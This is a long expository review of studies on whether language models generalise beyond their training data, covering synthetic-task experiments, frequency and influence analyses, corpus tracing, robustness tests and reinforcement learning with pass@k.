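Zhao and colleagues call this kind of further training a patch, because it widens the range of cases the model has been trained on without giving it any general ability to handle cases outside that range. That description seems right, but the speed of the repair also suggests that the model already had most of what it needed. It had learned to apply F1 and to apply two operations in a row, and a few dozen examples were apparently enough to connect the two skills. For a business, such a gap is cheap to fill once somebody has found it, though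 finding it may well cost more.

The benefits of further training did not always extend to other strings, however. In a separate experiment, the test strings contained familiar letters in unfamiliar arrangements. Further training helped when the new examples closely resembled the test strings, but did almost nothing once they differed in three positions. Someone who wants to fix such a weakness with further training therefore needs examples very similar to the inputs the model fails on.

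To see whether larger models behave the same way, Zhao and colleagues continued the training of two general-purpose ones on DataAlchemy problems. On the held-back combination, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got 8.52 per cent right, and Qwen3 with 14 billion got 0.01 per cent. Both got everything right on the trained combinations and nothing right when the test used a new operation. This is weaker evidence about large models than it seems, because the researchers put each model through 24,000 training steps of 128 examples, or about three million examples of one narrow exercise. That much repetition can make a model stop using what it learned earlier. The labels F1 and F2 also mean nothing outside the exercise. We can't tell from this experiment how either model, in its original state, would have handled a plain English request to shift the letters by 13 places twice.

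### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also make excellent predictions for reasons that don't extend to other tasks. Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' later positions very accurately, including in solar systems it had not seen.

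Johannes Kepler could also predict where planets would go, because he had found that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law explains tides, comets and falling apples. To find out whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, then used a program to search for a simple formula that matched its outputs. The formula looked nothing like Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another, as if the network had many local rules of thumb instead of a single law.

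Ziming Liu and colleagues returned to the problem in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) and got a different result by changing the set-up. They had the network predict positions as continuous numbers instead of choosing from a list of discrete values, and they added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they limited its input to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the force.

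The last change works because of what a network can do with a long record. If it can see most of an orbit, it can draw the ellipse through the past positions and read off the next one, without any notion of force. With only the last two positions, x₁ and x₂, it can't draw the ellipse. The next position is then approximately

x₃ = 2x₂ − x₁ + a × (time step)²

where a is the acceleration, so the network can predict well only by working out a, and with it the force. The researchers knew which law they were after, and the restriction gave the network a useful hint, namely that the future depends only on the present state. Still, they didn't give it the formula. The two papers together suggest that the failure in 2025 came from that particular training arrangement and not from a limit on what transformers can learn. They also suggest that prediction alone, without some such hint, is an unreliable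 way to get to the underlying law.

### How much a more varied training set helps

If models rely on recipes when their data is monotonous, more varied data should help. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, tested this with small computer programs. They listed about seven million formulas built from x, the four arithmetic operations and functions such as sine and square root, with at most six operations each. A model received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a formula that reproduced all of them.

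The researchers measured the distance between two formulas both by behaviour (the shapes of their curves) and by structure (how their operations nest inside one another). They then built three training sets of a million formulas each, one spread evenly over behaviours, one spread evenly over structures, and one chosen for variety in both. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt.

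| Training set varied in | Test varied in both | Test varied in behaviour | Test varied in structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| Behaviour | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Both | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |

The model with the doubly varied training set solved about 19 per cent of the problems on every test, while the model trained for variety of behaviour solved only about 10 per cent outside its own kind of test. The doubly varied set therefore nearly doubled success on unfamiliar mixtures of problems. But the behaviour-trained model did better on its own kind of test, solving 30.5 per cent against 18.9 for the doubly varied model. These scores are low, but they count only first attempts, which understate what the models can do. Anyone can check a formula against the 1,000 pairs, so a user could let the model try ten times and keep whichever answer fits. With ten attempts,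 the doubly varied model solved between 44 and 49 per cent.

Voigt and colleagues also withheld whole regions of the collection, training models on the 80 per cent of formulas nearest the centre and testing them on the outer 20 per cent. Unfamiliar behaviour made no difference, as the models solved 13.1 per cent of formulas both inside and outside the training region. Unfamiliar structure lowered the score from 18.8 to 13.0 per cent. So the models could produce a new kind of curve from familiar arrangements of operations but had more trouble with new arrangements.

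They read this as a basic weakness of transformers, but formulas with unusual structures may just be harder, for example because they are longer. To rule that out, one would need to test a model on the outer formulas after training it on some of them. The 13 per cent score is also well above the near-zero scores in DataAlchemy, which suggests that training on a million different formulas leads to less rigid behaviour than training on three recipes.

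Larger models were more accurate, but each further gain required multiplying the computing power again, and the gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar structures did not close. The largest model had eight layers. Unlike current coding systems, none of the models wrote out intermediate steps or tested its formula before answering, so the experiment measures what a small network can do in a single guess.

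Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, looked inside the network to see whether variety changes how it solves a problem. Their models read an example such as "cat dog dog", followed by "pen cup", and had to continue with "cup". If the example was "cat dog cat", the correct answer was "pen". The actual experiments used arbitrary tokens instead of words. A model could solve this by learning a rule about the first and second items that works for any items, or by learning patterns specific to particular tokens.

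To distinguish the two, they recorded the network's internal activity at the third item, averaged it over many examples for each pattern, and subtracted one average from the other. They then added this difference to the activity during a new problem, without changing the tokens. If the network represents the pattern separately from the tokens, it should now give the other pattern's answer. They called the share of problems in which this happened the flip rate.

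The flip rate depended strongly on variety:

- With 200 different training examples it was near zero, and from 100,000 upwards it was 100 per cent.
- With a vocabulary of 50 tokens it was zero, with 100 tokens it was 5 per cent, and from 500 tokens it was close to 100 per cent.
- With 100 tokens and two patterns it was 5 per cent, but with ten patterns it was 95 per cent.

Some arithmetic helps explain the effect of vocabulary size. With 50 tokens there are about 11 million possible problems, and two million training examples cover 18 per cent of them, so habits tied to particular tokens work on many problems. With 10,000 tokens there are about 2 × 10^16 problems, of which the training examples cover practically none, and a general rule becomes the easiest thing to learn.

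The rule also helped outside the training distribution. Li and Webb trained some models on data in which each token appeared only in the first role or only in the second, then swapped the roles in the test. Models with vocabularies of 100 tokens failed, but models with larger vocabularies answered correctly, even though the flip rate fell to nearly zero under this training. A network may therefore generalise well without showing this internal sign of a rule.

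DataAlchemy has an alphabet of 26 letters, smaller than any vocabulary Li and Webb tried with these patterns. This may partly explain why its models did so badly on familiar letters in unfamiliar arrangements. It doesn't fully explain the result, because Li and Webb tested known patterns with tokens in new roles, not patterns missing from the training data. Their networks were also small, at around 90 million parameters, and had only one or two kinds of puzzle to learn.

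The result held even for a plain network without attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate the words in a passage to one another. Howard and others who attribute the limits of language models to how neural networks fit curves would have to explain why the same network learns habits tied to particular tokens from one data set and a general rule from another. Small-vocabulary models also learned the rule eventually if training continued long after they reached good accuracy. So variety helps a model learn a rule sooner, but may not be strictly necessary.

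### Outplaying everyone in the training data

Silver and Sutton argue that imitation is unlikely to take a model past human ability. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model that imitates weak chess players can play better than they do. Using about a billion human games from Lichess, the researchers trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in a game's written record. The models were not given the board or the rules. Each one trained only on games by players below a certain rating, then played 300 games against versions of the chess program Stockfish whose strength the researchers had measured.

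The models trained only on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

The first two succeeded because players' mistakes vary more than their good moves do. Suppose that three players each find the best move in some position 60 per cent of the time, and that each makes a different blunder the rest of the time. A model that imitates all three equally will give the best move a probability of 60 per cent and each blunder about 13 per cent. If it picks moves with those probabilities, it plays as well as the average player. But if it always picks the most likely move, which amounts to taking a vote among the players, it never blunders in this position.

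A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest option. At temperature 1, it follows its probabilities as they are. At lower temperatures T, the usual method raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, the best move in the example gets

0.60² / (0.60² + 3 × 0.133²) ≈ 0.87,

and as T approaches zero, its probability approaches one. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their idealised setting, a model can't beat its best player at temperature 1, because its score is an average of the players' scores and an average can't exceed the highest of them. In the experiments, too, the models beat the players they had learned from only at low temperatures.

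Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the model with the cap of 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. These are presumably the positions where a weak player is most likely to make a losing mistake. The model still chose Stockfish's top-ranked move only 30 per cent of the time, up from 23.

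Voting doesn't correct a mistake that most players make, so a model at low temperature will make it every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why the third model failed. A player rated 1000 may be much like a 1500 player who makes more random errors, whereas a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in understanding. In support, they found that players in the higher-rated data varied less in the moves they chose. Another possible explanation is that networks of this size can't get much past 1500 whatever games they train on, since two models with different caps both ended at about that rating. Training a larger model with the same cap of 1500 would help decide between the two explanations.

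The experiment refutes the general claim that an imitator can't surpass the best of the people it imitates. It isn't evidence that imitation can produce superhuman play, since 1500 is an ordinary club player's rating. Zhang and colleagues also say that the only improvement they found came from removing errors, and that they saw no sign of ideas beyond a human expert's reach.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the work from chess to facts. They invented a world of fictional people and places and had simulated experts write about it, so that even a model with ordinary pretraining could not know the facts beforehand. When each of 100 experts was right about only 20 per cent of the facts, a model trained on their writings answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly. About 20 experts know any given fact, while the other 80 give many different wrong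 answers, so the correct answer is usually the most common one.

In practice, people often make the same errors, and then a vote no longer helps. But a model can still do better than all of its sources if people write mostly about what they know. In a second experiment, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even when each expert knew as little as 1 per cent of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about their own subjects. Combining different people's knowledge in this way is probably the most common way a chatbot outdoes any single person. The result also implies that a model will be less reliable on subjects that uninformed people write about a great deal.

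The hardest case requires joining facts that no single expert knows together. One expert might know where a person was born, and another which river runs through that town. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on such facts and on 80,000 examples that joined facts within one expert's field. It answered nearly all the questions about single facts correctly, but only 34 per cent of those that joined two experts' knowledge. Guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored about 20 per cent. The score rose steadily with more examples of joined facts, and more varied wording of the separate facts raised it to 37 per cent.

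When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, it got over 60 per cent right. Naming the town turns one unfamiliar question into two familiar ones, each of which some expert could have answered. So testing a model only on immediate answers can seriously underestimate what it can combine. Writing out steps did not help the DataAlchemy models, which had learned to write the wrong steps. Writing them out seems to help when the model can already do each step reliably and has seen enough examples of combining steps.

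### Models that have read only old text

Artificial data gives the experimenter full control, but the tasks are not much like real intellectual work. Some researchers have instead trained models on real text written before a certain date. They can then ask the models about later discoveries and check the answers against what was actually found.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the most demanding test of this kind. He would train a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. This would test the strongest claim about training data, that a model can't form a new concept. If the model succeeded, it couldn't be because the theory was in its training data.

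Researchers at the University of Zurich trained one version of Ranke-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on text up to 1913. They made it for historical research, so that people can question a model whose training text predates the First World War. Its cutoff is slightly late for Hassabis's test, because Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published an outline of general relativity in 1913. Machina Mirabilis has an earlier cutoff, 1900, and its test questions are about relativity and quantum theory.

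Even with an earlier date, a success would be hard to judge. Before 1900, physicists already knew that experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald had suggested that moving bodies contract. A model that combined these findings and ideas would have done something remarkable, but people could argue for years about how much of special relativity was already in the earlier work. The questioner can also give the answer away by describing only the three or four experiments that turned out to matter, in the terms a modern physicist would use, since this does much of Einstein's selecting for the model.

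A more modest test of the model talkie avoids most of this trouble. The model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on text from before 1931, when there were no electronic computers or programming languages. Given some example programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991, it can write a few correct one-line programs of its own. Running a program settles whether the answer is correct.

Strictly speaking, the model succeeded in a field that was entirely absent from its training data, though writing one-line programs after seeing examples is far from inventing programming. The examples in the prompt supply the notation, and arithmetic and logic were both familiar before 1931, so the model is extending old skills with new material from the prompt. It could not do this if models only copied. The result roughly fits Bonial and colleagues' account, in which the prompt directs a model's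 existing tendencies.

All of these results depend on the old text containing nothing newer, which is difficult to guarantee. A library may file a 1970 reprint, with its modern introduction and footnotes, under the date of the first edition. Later training can also introduce modern knowledge, for example if developers use a current model to write the sample conversations that teach the model trained on old text to answer questions. A leak matters far more here than in most tests, because a single paragraph on curved space-time could supply the idea that the model is supposed to produce without having seen it.

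Failure would be even harder to interpret than success. Ranke-4B was trained on about 80 billion tokens, and a modern corpus of 15 trillion is almost 190 times larger. A model that small, trained on so little text, would probably do poorly at physics whatever the date of the text. Researchers could allow for this by training a second model of the same size on the same amount of modern text and comparing the two on problems that both had the background to solve. If the modern model also failed at physics of the required difficulty, the old model's failure would be evidence about its size, not about the limits of its data. Hassabis's test needs a model that is trained only on text from before 1911 but can do original physics, and there may not be enough surviving text to train one by current methods.

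## Tracing the answers of large models to their training text

Researchers study the large models that people use by working backwards from a model's answers to its training text. They count how often the terms in a question appear in that text, estimate which documents affected an answer, or search for passages that an answer repeats. These methods need access to the text, so most of the evidence comes from open models or from developers who study their own models. When the text is private, researchers can estimate from the public web how common a task is, or alter a familiar question and see whether the model still gets it right.

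### Counting words in the training text

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a model is better at multiplying common numbers than rare ones. The researchers used GPT-J-6B, which has 6 billion parameters and a public training corpus. They counted how often each number appears in the corpus, then gave the model questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", with second numbers from 1 to 50. GPT-J's accuracy with 23 and with 24 differed by more than 20 percentage points, though someone who has learned to multiply should do about as well with either.

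They then ranked the first numbers by frequency and compared the top tenth with the bottom tenth. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 36 per cent of multiplications right overall, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the common numbers than on the rare ones. For addition it got 88 per cent right, and the gap was 17 points. Even the "rare" numbers appeared in the corpus millions of times. The gap disappeared on one task, converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. After eight examples the model got almost every conversion right, so frequency seems to matter less when the rule is very simple.

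Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar pattern in 34 models that match pictures with words or draw pictures from a description. They counted how often each of 4,029 concepts, such as a kind of fish or an activity, appeared in the training pictures and captions. Performance on a concept rose by the same amount each time its frequency grew by the same factor. If ten times as many examples raise a model's score on a concept from 40 to 50 per cent, reaching 60 takes a hundred times the original number, and reaching 70 takes a thousand times.

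Udandarao and colleagues checked whether the pattern arose only because common concepts have more near-copies of the test pictures in the training data. They removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a training set of 200 million, and trained a model on the rest. A concept's frequency still predicted the model's performance on it. This is good evidence for slow progress on things that a model must learn one by one, since nobody can work out what a tench looks like from pictures of other fish. It is weaker evidence about language models, and weaker still about skills that follow a rule.

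Counting mentions is also difficult because texts often refer to a person as "she" or "the minister" rather than by name. *LMEnt* (2025) marks 400 million mentions of 7.3 million people, places and things in a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens, including mentions by pronoun or description. Researchers can then sort questions by how often the subject and the answer appear in the same passage.

### Common tasks may also be easier

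Razeghi and colleagues say that they are not making a causal claim. Comparing common cases with rare ones can't alone show whether models do better on the common ones because they appeared more often in the training data or because they are easier. Common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. A bird species that few people photograph may also be harder to tell from its relatives than a dog is from a car.

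McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Embers of Autoregression* by choosing tasks that differ in frequency but need the same procedure. Their best example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Shifting by 13 places, which Zhao and colleagues called F1, is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers and puzzle hints. It is about 60 times more common in internet text than shifting by two, and over 100 times more common than shifting by 12. GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, both decoded 13-place messages much better than two-place ones. GPT-4 decoded a 12-place message that read "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

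Difficulty can't easily explain this. As Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) point out in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, counting along the alphabet takes more steps for a larger shift, so the 13-place cipher should if anything be harder than the two-place one. GPT-4 showed the same pattern in arithmetic. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When McCoy and colleagues asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

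The probability of the answer mattered as well as that of the task. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the hidden text was an ordinary sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was a jumble such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(sentence | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | sentence) × P(sentence)

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate sentence fits the coded message, and the second is how likely the sentence is in general. Only one sentence fits the message exactly, so the second factor makes no difference to a perfect decoder. If a model's decoding is slightly uncertain, several candidates remain, and the second factor favours the most ordinary one. This matters to anyone who needs unusual wording reproduced exactly, such as a contract clause that deliberately departs from the standard form, because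 the model's mistake is likely to be a fluent, normal-looking sentence.

Reinforcement learning reduced these effects without removing them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. The model made acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task, with 99.9 per cent accuracy, against 100 per cent for first letters. Most of the other gaps between common and rare tasks had closed too, but they came back when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking for a list in reverse alphabetical order when every word began with "i". On the shift cipher, accuracy still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely. The model also wrote more intermediate text for some rare tasks, even when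 it got them right, so a rare task may now take longer instead of causing more errors. The test is two years old, and many current systems can run code, which McCoy and colleagues suggested might avoid the problem.

A more direct way to rule out difficulty is to keep the test questions the same and change the training text. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, did this with models of up to 3.4 billion parameters that they trained from scratch. They measured how well a corpus matches a test with

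−Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w),

where Q(w) is the share of the test's words that are the word w, and P(w) is the same share in the corpus. If every word in the test makes up one word in 1,024 of the corpus, the score is 10 bits. If those words were twice as common in the corpus, it would be 9. A lower score therefore means a better match.

Kim and colleagues first compared existing corpora. Among the three used for their largest model, accuracy on all eight tests was higher when the corpus matched the test better. Because the corpora differ in quality and subject as well as vocabulary, the researchers next ranked the documents in a single corpus by how much each improved the match with a group of seven tests. They kept the best 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent, or the whole corpus, and trained models on 70 billion tokens from each selection. Accuracy on the seven tests rose each time they kept a smaller share,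 by about 14 percentage points per bit of improvement in the match. There was no such trend on four other tests. If the filter had simply picked better-written text, scores on those four should have risen too.

This is the strongest evidence here that performance depends on coverage, because neither the difficulty of the questions nor the amount of training can explain the difference. It doesn't show that the words themselves caused the difference, since a filter that favours the words of a science quiz will also favour documents about science. The models were also small, had no post-training, and answered multiple-choice questions by picking the option to which they assigned the highest probability, which is the kind of test where matching text should help most.

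McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, draws a much larger conclusion from the frequency evidence, arguing that language models express the "center of gravity" of what people have written on a subject, which makes them useful for established knowledge but leaves scientific and strategic breakthroughs out of reach. The evidence fits the center-of-gravity description well, but it doesn't show that breakthroughs are out of reach. McCoy and colleagues explicitly claim only that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them. Text can also be likely in a given context without being common in general. For example, each line of a new proof can be the natural next line after the ones before it, even though nobody has written the whole proof. So frequency studies support the claim that models do worse further from their training examples, but they leave open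 whether a model can surpass the people it learned from or form a new concept.

### Estimating which documents affected an answer

Counting terms shows that training text matters, but not how. A model might do well on common multiplications because it has memorized the answers, or because it has learned the method better from more examples. To tell which, it would help to know which documents an answer depends on.

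Suppose that a model correctly gives the height of Mount Everest, and we want to know whether a particular web page helped. The direct way would be to delete the page, train the model again and see whether the answer became less likely. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of pages, so researchers use an influence function, which estimates the result from the finished model:

influence ≈ gᵀ H⁻¹ d

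Here d is the direction in which training on the page pushes the model's weights, and g is the direction in which training on the answer would push them. If the two directions align, the page made the answer more likely. H describes how the total training error curves as the weights change. Multiplying by H⁻¹ accounts for the fact that the rest of the data constrains some weights more than others. A score of 1 means the page makes the answer about 2.7 times as probable. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10^19 entries, so researchers approximate it.

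In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They first checked the method on a smaller scale by removing the highest-scoring documents from a model's fine-tuning data and training it again. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. They then scored 5 million pretraining documents against 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones for each model. Typical mathematical tasks were working out (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line between two points, and solving an equation for x.

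For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were about 7 per cent and zero, even though Ruis and colleagues counted an answer as present if its steps were spread over several documents. They did find worked steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but those documents had little influence.

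The influential documents for mathematics mostly showed how to do the calculation. One contained a short JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line from two points, and another was an exam question about the formula for a slope. Documents like these were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even when the numbers differed. This overlap was mostly absent between factual questions, and between control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning.

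The difference makes sense because the two kinds of question need different information. One factual question was when the Beinecke Library opened. A model can't derive the year from documents about other libraries, so it depends on the few documents that state it. The formula for a slope is the same for every pair of points, so a model can learn it from thousands of documents, none of which has to contain the numbers in the question. Consistent with this, Ruis and colleagues found that the models relied less on each individual document for reasoning than for facts, especially the larger model.

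These results are evidence against the idea that models only copy, at least for simple mathematics. They are compatible with the frequency studies, because a model can learn a general method and still apply it more reliably to numbers that appear more often in its training data. They also suggest that developers need to include enough good examples of each method rather than cover every case.

Ruis and colleagues discuss a less flattering explanation, that the documents with the answers might have been in the part of the training data they didn't score. The 5 million documents they scored were a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the whole. They think this explanation is unlikely, because the questions used small numbers and the sample already contained many of the answers. It seems weak for (7 − 4) × 7 but would be harder to dismiss for a difficult problem whose solution appears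 on only a handful of web pages. The study also left out the second stage of training and treated the attention mechanism as fixed.

Models don't use all the facts in their training text, although facts are where that text should limit them most. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, let models look up passages from standard pretraining data sets while answering questions. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, this helped as much as using about five times the computing power in pretraining. The gains remained after they removed passages that overlapped with the test. So scores can rise without any new data, contrary to the argument for small steps.

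### Searching a whole corpus

Influence scores require too much computation for trillions of tokens. Searching the whole corpus for the model's exact words requires less. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for the OLMo models. Their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all their training data. The largest model's training data contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents.

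Because checking every phrase of an answer against that much text would take far too long, the tool uses an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, much as a dictionary lists words. To find the longest match that starts at a given point in the answer, the tool looks up where the text from that point on would fall in the list. One of the two neighbouring entries must begin with the longest match. The tool does this for every starting point, keeps the longest and most unusual matches, and shows the documents they come from. An answer of about 450 tokens takes around 4.5 seconds.

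In one example, an OLMo model correctly solved a counting problem from AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The tool found the model's line calculating the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 (210) word for word in the post-training data. The model may have copied the line, but anyone who solves such a problem correctly might write it too. A match like this shows that the step was in the training data, but not whether the model could have chosen it without training on the whole solution. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output.

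The absence of a match does not prove originality either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace loses track of copied code when somebody renames the variables. Each new name breaks the match, leaving only short fragments that many programs share. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it was far worse than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. If Claude's C compiler did borrow from LLVM, as Howard thinks, a search for identical text would probably miss it, because the two are written in different languages.

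### Altering a familiar question

When the training data is private, researchers can take a question that is probably in it and change a detail that shouldn't make the question harder. The best-known test is GSM-Symbolic, published in 2024, for which researchers at Apple turned school mathematics problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. The models of the time scored lower when only the numbers changed, and much lower when the problem included an irrelevant remark. The first result is weaker evidence than the second because new numbers can make the arithmetic harder.

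In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tried a smaller change on somewhat newer models. They put single-character typos into 5 per cent of the words in MMLU questions.

| Model | Correct without typos (%) | Correct with typos (%) | Increase in wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7 | 51.0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1 | 74.9 | 41 |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3 | 86.5 | 55 |

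GPT-5-thinking-nano, the only one of the three that reasons at length, lost the fewest points. But its wrong answers, which were few to begin with, increased by more than half, a larger proportional increase than for the other two. Most of its written reasoning showed signs that it had detected the typo. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, because a typo that turns "not" into "now" changes the question's meaning.

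The web is also full of typos, so they may not be out-of-distribution for these models. Suresh and colleagues therefore trained a small model only on clean children's stories, so that any typo would be new to it. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal activity into features, which roughly correspond to concepts. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30 per cent more features became active than for clean text. Llama also activated more features as typos increased and its accuracy fell. Active features can be counted before the model answers, so the count could serve as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. Like the distances in Bonnasse-Gahot's experiments, though, it comes from the model's own representations.

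### Test questions in the training data

All of these tests are hard to interpret if the model has already seen the questions. Ruis and colleagues note that many common benchmarks overlap heavily with pretraining data, and that removing exact copies doesn't fix this, because a reworded question can also raise a model's score. A model may therefore use a general method on one problem and recall the answer to the next, and its overall score won't show which problems it solved which way.

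Coding benchmarks can also end up in training data. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of coding ability, gives a model real bugs to fix in public software projects and then runs tests on its code. In February 2026, OpenAI audited the benchmark and found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests were faulty. A faulty test can lower a model's score by rejecting a correct fix, while having seen the problem raises it. If a test accepts only the exact fix that the project's programmers chose, a model that remembers that fix will pass, while one that works out an equally good fix will fail.

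## Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

The argument for small steps fails if reinforcement learning can give a model abilities that pretraining did not. Researchers disagree about whether it can, partly because they disagree about when an ability counts as new.

### How a model learns from a verifier

A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works in rounds. The model writes several answers to one problem, choosing among likely tokens at random so that the answers differ. A verifier gives each answer a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An algorithm then works out how each score compares with the others for that problem:

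advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely. Training then continues with the next problem.

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. After the adjustment, the model is a little more likely to reason as it did in the two successful attempts, even though nobody has shown it how to solve the problem.

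If all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problem, even though it has the most to learn from the hardest problems. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct answer. If it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, only about one group in 12,500 contains a correct answer.

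### Counting successes over many attempts

Much of the dispute is about a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the probability that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. It therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts, and a 92 per cent chance in 256.

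Researchers don't know p, so they collect n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. If 2 answers out of 10 are right, for instance, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53 per cent.

A model can do much better after reinforcement learning at k = 1 and still do worse at large k. Suppose a base model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem in a test, and training raises that chance to 90 per cent on 60 per cent of the problems but lowers it to zero on the rest. At the first attempt, the trained model gets 54 per cent right and the base model 1 per cent. But the trained model can never solve more than 60 per cent of the test, and the base model passes that level at 92 attempts per problem. Training can have this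 effect because a model's probabilities must add up to one, so making one approach more likely makes others less likely, including some that would have solved a different problem.

### What happened in real models

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, where they compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They tested Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six sets of mathematics problems, ranging from school exercises to competition questions. They also tested models on programming and on mathematical questions about pictures.

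The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models gained more from extra attempts and overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a trained model began nearly 30 points ahead but eventually fell behind.

The researchers also tracked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model over 450 steps of training on 2,000 hard mathematics problems, and held back 821 similar problems for testing. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved.

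| Training steps | Practice problems, 1 attempt | Practice problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the share of new problems the model solved at the first attempt, but the share it solved within 256 attempts fell by about five points, or some 43 problems. Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps. After that, the model kept improving on its training problems but hardly improved on new ones, which suggests that it was memorising. The later decline at 256 attempts may therefore come from training too long on a small set of problems.

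At 150 steps the drop in score was under one point, and some other training algorithms caused no drop. With Reinforce++, the trained model scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts on all three sets of problems compared. The evidence that training added very little at 256 attempts is firmer than the evidence that it lowered scores.

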